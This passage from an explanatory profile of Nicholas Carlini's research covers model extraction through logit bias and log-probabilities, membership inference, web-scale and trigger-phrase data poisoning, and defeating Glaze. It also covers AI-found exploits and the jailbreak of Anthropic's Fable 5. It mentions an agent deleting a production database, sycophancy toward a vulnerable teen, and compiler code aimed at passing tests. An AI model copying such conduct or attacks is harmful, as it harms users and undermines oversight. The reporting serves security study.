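The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The book was also unusually well memorized. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. They told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

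Findings like these bear on copyright law because a memorized book may count as a copy. AI companies argue that training is fair use, a US exception to copyright, partly because it transforms the material into something new. That argument is weaker when the output is the original text. By January 2026, as Ahmed and colleagues recount, US courts had decided two such cases, *Bartz* against Anthropic and *Kadrey* against Meta, and held that training can be fair use, within limits. The judges in both cases noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence of models reproducing their works. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a court in Munich held that both the memorized text inside a model and the text it outputs can infringe copyright, drawing on computer science research showing that models can contain their training data. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. The US Copyright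 Office said in a May 2025 report that the copyright status of a model's weights depends on whether the model has memorized substantial protected expression.

The book results provide the kind of evidence that was missing in the two US cases, though for different works. A court may still consider how hard the extraction was, and treat a model that continues a novel on request differently from one that does so only after thousands of jailbreak attempts.

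### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. That fact alone can reveal private information. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was used learns that the person has cancer.

High confidence about a record doesn't prove that a model was trained on it, because some examples are easy for every model. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Carlini and colleagues account for this with an attack called LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains many models, half with the record and half without, and measures how confident each group is about it. Suppose models trained with a certain photograph are typically 97% confident about it, and the others 60%. If the target model is 95% confident, it was probably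 trained on the photograph. For an easier photograph, both groups might be 99% confident, and the result would correctly be inconclusive.

The paper also changed how researchers score these attacks. Average accuracy can hide a serious leak, because an attack that identifies one person in a thousand with near certainty and guesses about everyone else is right only about half the time. Carlini and his co-authors instead fixed a very low rate of false alarms and counted the correct identifications. On CIFAR-10, with one false alarm per thousand non-members, LiRA identified about 8% of the training images. It was roughly ten times as effective as earlier attacks at low false-alarm rates. But the attacker has to train many comparison models, which takes so much computation that it is rarely practical for a large language model.

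### Stealing part of a production model

Weights are harder to recover than text because a model never outputs them directly. In 2020 Carlini and two co-authors copied small neural networks almost exactly using only their outputs, but the method didn't carry over to large language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer of commercial models.

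The attack uses the shape of that layer. A language model reduces its input to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The hidden state might have a few thousand numbers and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens, so the logits contain far less independent information than 100,000 unrelated numbers would.

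A toy model shows why. It has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b. Its last layer computes the four logits as a, b, a + b and 2a − b. The attacker can't see any of this, but sends three prompts and reads off the logits:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 7, 5 |

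The third row of logits is the sum of the first two, so it adds nothing new. However many prompts the attacker sends, every row will be some combination of the first two, so the attacker can infer that the hidden state has two numbers. On a real model, the attacker collects thousands of rows and uses singular value decomposition to count how many are independent. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the true size of its hidden state.

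The attacker can also recover most of the layer itself from the same rows. The first two prompts gave the first token logits of 3 and 1, the second token 1 and 2, and the third token 4 and 3. The third token's pair is the sum of the other two, as in the secret formula. The attacker therefore recovers the layer "up to a transformation", which means learning how all the tokens' weights relate to one another but not the original numbers, because a different matrix paired with a suitably adjusted hidden state would produce identical logits.

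No commercial service showed users the full set of logits. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their logits. Together, these features let an attacker work out how far each token's logit was from the highest one. In the first prompt above, the fourth token has the highest logit, 5, and the second token has a logit of 1. Adding 10 to the second token's logit raises it to 11, so the two log-probabilities differ by 6. Subtracting the 10 shows that the second token's logit was originally 4 below the fourth's. Each query could measure four tokens this way against the same top token, and the attacker repeated the process through the whole vocabulary.

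With OpenAI's permission, the team tested five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

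OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The team deleted the recovered weights. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One fix the paper suggests, blocking queries that combine the bias option with log-probabilities, makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

The stolen layer is a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. Its size does give a clue to the size of the whole model, which companies had been keeping secret. The attack mattered mainly because nobody had previously extracted exact weights from a deployed commercial language model, and it required only two ordinary features of a public service.

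### Data poisoning

Attackers can also change a model's behavior by planting examples in its training data, which is called data poisoning. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are mostly lists of web addresses, and anyone who trains on one has to download the images. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how Carlini and his co-authors bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in each of several datasets, at a cost they put at about $60. A study from October 2025 suggests that even a small amount of poisoned data can matter. Souly, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a hidden trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after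 the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If the number needed stays constant, poisoning doesn't get harder as training sets grow. The study tested only this fairly harmless behavior, and it leaves open whether the pattern holds for much larger models or more complicated attacks.

### Machine unlearning

People who don't want a model to use their data can ask the developer to remove it after training. Research on machine unlearning looks for ways to do this without retraining the whole model. Interest in it grew with the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that the term now covers two different goals. One is to remove the influence of particular data from the model, and the other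 is to stop the model from producing certain outputs. Carlini is not an author, but several of his regular collaborators are.

Removing a document from a trained model is difficult because no particular set of weights holds it. The sure method is to train a new model without the document, which is usually too expensive for each request. Some methods reduce the amount of retraining, but developers have to plan for them before training, so they can't help with a model already trained without them. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore only suppress outputs, through further training or a filter.

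Suppressing data can leave it in the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to recite *Harry Potter* when asked directly, but it still contained nearly the whole book. Researchers tend to judge unlearning by prompting the model and checking that the unwanted material no longer appears. Extraction research shows that this test is weak, since a longer or stranger prompt may succeed where a plain one fails. Qi and colleagues, for example, brought back protected biology knowledge by reformatting the questions.

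Removing material from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce it. A model may output a phone number that wasn't in its training data because it has learned the format of phone numbers. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The character appeared in its training data only in people's personal photographs, but it could still draw him. A model may also infer a person's health from data about similar people, even after the developer has removed that person's own records. Removing more material would help, but there is no clear point at which to stop. To be sure of excluding Spider-Man, a developer might have to remove comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue.

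Bogen and colleagues still see uses for unlearning, but which method is adequate depends on what the law requires. If a statute requires a company to delete someone's data from the training set, filtering the outputs probably won't satisfy it. If the complaint is that a chatbot recites song lyrics, a good filter may be enough, although the filter needs some record of the lyrics to recognize them. They ask judges and policymakers to expect imperfect results even from a company's best efforts.

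### Glaze

Artists can instead try to spoil the data before anyone trains on it. A forger can fine-tune an image generator (train it a little further) on a handful of an artist's pictures so that it imitates the artist's style. Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, so that the generator's encoder represents it as if it were in another style. The altered picture is in effect an adversarial example, with the artist as attacker and the forger as defender.

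That reversal is the weakness, because the forger now has the advantage of going second. Once someone has downloaded a protected picture, the artist can't change that copy, but the forger can wait for better tools. Carlini and his co-authors tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024).

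Switching from the fine-tuning script that Glaze's designers had tested to a standard one was enough to weaken its protection considerably. The researchers then tried simple ways of cleaning the pictures before fine-tuning. The most effective simple method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with an off-the-shelf tool, which removes the noise and much of the protection. Glaze's designers had tested a version that used JPEG compression instead of noise and found that the protection survived. But the enlarging tool had been trained on noisy images, so it handled noise well and made compression flaws worse.

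Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned image models on 18 pictures from each of ten artists and asked online workers to compare the imitations with ones made from unprotected art. They concluded that a forger could easily get around all three tools, and that the resulting imitations could be indistinguishable in quality from those made from unprotected art. The judges were not artists. Most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part in a study that exposed the tools' limits. The researchers argue that laypeople's opinions still matter because laypeople buy art.

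The researchers told the toolmakers before publishing, and the Glaze team thanked them for it in a public reply. The team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on Glaze 1 and some effect on version 2.0. But it maintained that the attack often damages the picture, especially faces and heavily textured art, and so destroys some of the style the forger wants to copy. The team later added that the researchers' code gave better images than the team's first reconstruction of the attack. It responded by releasing Glaze 2.1, which has extra protection against this method.

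So the written dispute is mainly about whether to offer artists a protection that someone will probably break, and less about advance notice. The Glaze team took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and answered that antivirus programs and spam filters are imperfect too, that artists suffer harm every day, and that most artists understand they will have to keep updating. The paper concludes more narrowly that these tools give a false sense of security and can't protect artists reliably, and it calls for other kinds of protection.

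The Glaze team is right that a breakable tool can still be useful, particularly against forgers who won't bother to clean the pictures. The comparison with antivirus software is weaker, because an update protects a computer from then on, while re-glazing a portfolio does nothing about copies that forgers already have. An artist who posts work only because Glaze seems to make it safe could end up worse off. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* describes another group's later attack, LightShed, which detects and removes the changes made by Glaze and its companion tool Nightshade. The two tools have been downloaded almost nine million times.

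### Why publish attacks?

In June 2024, the month the Glaze attack became public, Carlini wrote "Why I Attack", an essay about his motives for doing security research, which Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* lists in its notes to a later interview. He and his co-authors had already defended publication in their model-stealing paper. They wrote that a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that malicious people are likely to find the simple ones themselves. They had some evidence that others would find such flaws, because another research group discovered the same one at about the same time. They also argued that documenting a vulnerability early lets others build safer systems.

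This defense fits model stealing well, because OpenAI and Google could fix their services for everyone at once and did so before the details came out. It fits Glaze less well, since no update can protect pictures already in circulation and the paper shows forgers what works. However, the methods were mostly ordinary image-processing tools that had existed since Glaze first appeared, so forgers had little need of the paper, and it was more useful to artists deciding whether to post their work.

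## His views on AI's usefulness, dangers and future

Carlini studied language models for years without expecting them to be very useful. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), an essay he published just before joining Anthropic, he looked back at his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and found that he had been plainly wrong. He had treated the models as "fun toys" that might handle a narrow job such as translation. He still thought so after Google released PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes.

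Using the models changed his mind. In "How I Use 'AI'", an August 2024 essay quoted by Willison, Carlini wrote that he had spent at least a few hours a week with language models over the past year, and estimated that he now wrote code at least 50% faster. He had them automate tedious tasks, write one-off scripts and teach him programming frameworks he had never used. He also measured whether models could do such tasks, using nearly 100 automated tests drawn from his own requests. One test prompts a model to write a C program that draws the American flag, then runs the program and has another model identify the picture.

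By February 2026 he was handing whole projects to AI. He had several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the result. According to Willison, Lattner found it remarkable that the compiler resembled what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. But several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than building a general compiler. Lattner concluded that AI systems are good at assembling known techniques and working toward a measurable goal, but weaker at the open-ended generalization that production software needs. Carlini had spent years finding a similar weakness in defenses that did well only on their designers' own tests.

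### Wide error bars

In his March 2025 essay, Carlini argued against being confident about AI in either direction. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if, in three to five years, models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if the models of 2030 were cheaper and better in ordinary ways but had not upended anything. He expected an outcome between the two.

Carlini aims most of the essay at people who think language models have a built-in limit, because he used to be one of them. Critics compare improving these models to building taller towers to reach the moon, which brings the builder closer but can never succeed. Physics explains why the towers fail, but Carlini points out that nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Critics instead name things that models will never do, and models then do them. Carlini himself was fairly sure in about 2021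 that a system trained only to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

He therefore asks anyone who believes in a limit to name it in advance, and to admit the mistake if a model crosses it. He suggests four candidates:

- Models can't learn from a small amount of data, such as the rules of a new board game.
- Models can't produce anything better than their training data.
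- Models can't reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead.
- Models can't create new knowledge.

He thought the evidence had already partly refuted the first three. Language models trained on chess games between weak players, for example, can play at a higher level than in any game they trained on. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it can write out its reasoning over thousands of tokens.

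Carlini called new knowledge "maybe the last barrier", but he doubted that anyone could define it, because most new ideas are old ones applied to a different problem. Some of his own papers do this, including the one that applied network security to the collection of training data.

In mathematics, models crossed this line in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. They also produced a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A lot of human mathematics recombines known techniques, so a critic who dismissed such a proof for doing so would have to dismiss that work too. P versus NP, which Carlini had mentioned as a result that would impress anyone, is still open. It is the question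 of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

In the essay, Carlini describes two possible futures. In the growth story, language models help build their successors, much as each generation of computer chips helped engineers design the next. His example is DeepSeek's R1, whose developers gave an existing model hard problems and trained it to do more of whatever had led to right answers. He thought it somewhat unlikely that models would rewrite their own code and improve explosively, but he thought better training data might be enough. If nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation on the current one's output, he would become much more skeptical of this story.

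Carlini's story of how AI progress might plateau is based on the US space program. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in its first seven years, and someone extrapolating in the 1960s might have expected a moon base. Then the share fell by half within five years and never recovered. Spending on the largest language models also rose quickly, from tens of thousands of dollars for GPT-2 in 2019 to tens of millions five years later. If investors tired of hype before they saw returns, progress could stop even without a technical limit. Carlini saw a possible early sign of this in GPT-4.5, which cost much more than GPT-4 and seemed only slightly better.

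He leaned toward thinking an obstacle would eventually appear, but admitted he did not know what it would be and had no evidence beyond the general experience that scaling things up causes unexpected problems. He also wondered whether doubters now had the burden of proof, since the trend had already held across six orders of magnitude.

So far, events have been closer to the growth scenario, though his three to five years aren't up. The essay deserves only limited credit for this, because a forecast that allows for nearly anything is hard to get wrong. Its request to name a line is more useful, because that line can prove wrong.

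*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) is a quiz of about 30 questions. Half ask for the probability that something will happen, and the rest ask for a range that the reader is 90% sure will contain the answer. A reader whose 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time was much too confident. Readers can ask for an email each January from 2026 to 2030 that compares their answers with what happened. Carlini made the quiz because many people he talked to had firm opinions about AI, and he thought that five years earlier they would have been equally firm and completely wrong. They also tended to make claims too vague to check, such as "AIs can never reason", rather than claims that a result could disprove, such as "an AI will never beat a human at Go".

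### Are large language models worth it?

In October 2025 Carlini gave a keynote at the Conference on Language Models, and the next month he published a longer version as *Are large language models worth it?* (2025). He began by disclosing that he works for a company that trains these models, so he would gain financially if they succeed. He said he believed he would quit if he thought the models did more harm than good, but he told people to take both facts into account when judging his opinion.

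The talk is about harm from models that work, which he contrasts with technology that does harm because it fails, such as software that claims to recognize criminals by their faces. Some of his examples still involve failures, like the coding agent that deletes a company's production database, but people give an agent that much access only because it usually works. He had raised the same problem in his March essay, where his main worry about models that make things up was that they would do it rarely enough for companies to trust them with important decisions.

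Many of the harms he lists had already begun:

- Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data center, so its owner can pay far above the market rate, and people living nearby then have to pay more too.
- Models tend to agree with their users, which can be dangerous for vulnerable people. Carlini discusses a lawsuit by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself.
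- One company can shape what millions of people read. For a time, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict by searching for Musk's opinion and repeating it. Its developers called this unintended and said they had fixed it.
- Criminals who break into a computer usually encrypt the files and demand a ransom. A language model can read every file instead, look for an affair or a lie on a résumé, and write a personal blackmail letter. Some malware had started doing this.

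He also expected governments to use models for mass surveillance, which had previously required too many people. He thought that if models could do 90% of the work in a profession, many companies would fire 90% of the staff and leave the product as it was.

Researchers who study AI's present harms and those who worry about future catastrophes often accuse each other of distracting attention. Carlini compares them to two groups protesting against the same coal plant, one because of the soot on their houses and the other because of climate change. He gives three reasons why they needn't compete. He wants to recruit people who currently make models more capable, not move safety researchers from one problem to another. Researchers also have different skills and can't simply switch. And he thinks progress on either kind of harm currently helps with the other, though he accepts that this could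 change. For example, someone who expects extinction might think it reasonable to make every computer chip report its calculations to a government, while everyone else might see this as needless authoritarianism.

On extinction, he mostly disagrees with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He calls the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases, coherent but quite unlikely. Still, he doesn't dismiss it as science fiction, because people would have said the same of today's models ten years ago. If a machine were better than people at everything, he would probably agree that it could threaten human survival. If progress were about to stop, he would advise against working on the more remote risks. His disagreement with the book therefore depends partly on how capable models become, which he says he can't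 predict. He says there are good arguments against the book but doesn't give them. He had nevertheless begun to spend about half his time on risks he once dismissed as science fiction.

Because the future is so uncertain, he recommends writing if-then statements in advance. For example, he supports releasing model weights openly as long as the models can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. If a model ever reaches that point, he has already decided what to do and has less room to rationalize. But people can disagree about what counts as "easily", and the example covers only extreme harm. It gives no guidance about a model that is very good at breaking into computers, which he faced a few months later.

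He generally thinks of software as a tool and wouldn't restrict debuggers just because criminals use them. But he wouldn't let people enrich uranium in their garages either, and he refused to rule out that models might one day belong in that category. He said he didn't know the answer to the question in his title. He was sure only that too few people were working on the risks. By his count, about 80% of the papers at the conference were about making models better, and between 10% and 20% related to safety.

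### Models that find software flaws

In that talk Carlini predicted that models would soon find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. He cited CyberGym, a benchmark of about a thousand programs with known flaws. The best model found roughly 13% of the flaws when the benchmark came out. Months later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 66% when allowed thirty attempts at each. He considered thirty attempts fair because an attacker can tell immediately whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

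His prediction came true within months. In March 2026 he told security experts in San Francisco that AI had helped him find and exploit serious flaws in a web-publishing program and in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet. He had never found a major flaw in either before, according to JBizNews' *The Skeptic Anthropic Hired to Break Its AI Now Helps Calm Washington*. The Linux flaw dated from 2003. He also had several hundred crashes he had not yet had time to check. A crash may be harmless, so these are not confirmed vulnerabilities, but the backlog suggests that models can produce possible flaws faster than people can verify them, let alone fix them.

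Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos, was stronger. Carlini said he had found more bugs with it in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life, a remark repeated in 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Anthropic reported that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while the company's previous best model had produced two.

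Outsiders had trouble judging these claims. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called the published examples a "highlight reel" and noted that Anthropic had not said how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable. Many false alarms could overwhelm software maintainers with useless reports. Washington Examiner's *Security expert* reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were "pure hype". Anthropic replied that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of the most serious vulnerabilities in important software.

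The strongest outside support came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. While testing Mythos on one version of the browser, it found and fixed 271 issues, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers felt "vertigo" at the results, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026). The comparison is rough because the browser versions differed, but Mozilla had little reason to count false flaws, since it had to fix them itself.

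The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The contrast between 181 Firefox attacks and two fits this finding, because it measures exploitation. Carlini's own experience also involves finding flaws, where the evidence of a gain is less settled. He is an expert who knows where to look and what to ask, so his results don't show what a beginner could do.

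Later work strengthened the evidence that models can exploit vulnerabilities. In *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team described five attacks developed with an unreleased model. Two let an attacker in through the Chrome and Safari browsers after a single click. The others bypassed the Android lock screen, remotely knocked Windows machines out of service, and ran an attacker's code on Linux without any action by the user. Anthropic again chose which results to show, so they provide little evidence of how often the model fails. But an attacker needs only one success, and the targeted programs are among the most carefully defended in the world.

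### Mythos, Fable 5 and the June 2026 dispute

According to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, Carlini started testing Mythos in February 2026, when Anthropic opened it to internal review, and its abilities staggered him. JBizNews reports that he told colleagues the company shouldn't release it. He reportedly repeated this in an internal note two days after his March talk.

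Anthropic did hold Mythos back, giving a preview in April to selected organizations under a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. According to Lawfare, Anthropic described these safeguards as stricter than ideal and said that British government testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The company conceded that completely preventing such jailbreaks was probably impossible. It also kept all data sent to the models for 30 days to help detect new attacks.

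Fable 5 stayed online for three days. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the US government on June 11 that its researchers had got around the safeguards. The next day, the government imposed export controls that barred every foreign national from using Fable and Mythos, including those living in the United States and many of Anthropic's employees. The company took both models offline for everyone, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes.

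The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had not taken the problem seriously. Anthropic answered that the government had approved the release, that the jailbreak was simple, and that it worked on other companies' models too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, said the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask.

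Three days after the shutdown, Carlini and two other senior technical staff were due at the Commerce Department for talks, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that government specialists judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and that the company made more before the models returned on July 1.

JBizNews calls Carlini's shift "striking" because he had urged Anthropic not to release the model and was now helping to defend its release. The article, which an Anthropic AI system helped prepare, quotes no argument from him about Fable 5, so the public case for release comes mainly from the company. Critics accused Anthropic as a whole of the same reversal. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to cynics who see the warnings as marketing, because Anthropic had called Mythos too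 dangerous for the public and then released a version of it two months later.

Anthropic replies that a controlled release is safer than holding a model back indefinitely, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws, and others will build similar models whether or not Anthropic releases its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that holding Mythos back for four months was evidence of the company's caution.

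The two positions are compatible. In March Carlini opposed releasing a model before software makers had time to prepare. Fable 5 came with safeguards, after Anthropic's partners had spent two months fixing flaws. But the case for releasing it depends on those safeguards, and Carlini's own research gives reason to doubt that they would stop a determined attacker. If, as Moussouris argues in defense of Fable 5, the questions that exposed flaws were ones any defender would ask, a filter can't block them without also blocking defenders, and attackers can ask them too. In that case, the release makes sense only if defenders can repair their software faster than attackers can exploit it. Carlini's hundreds of unchecked crashes suggest that this will be hard.
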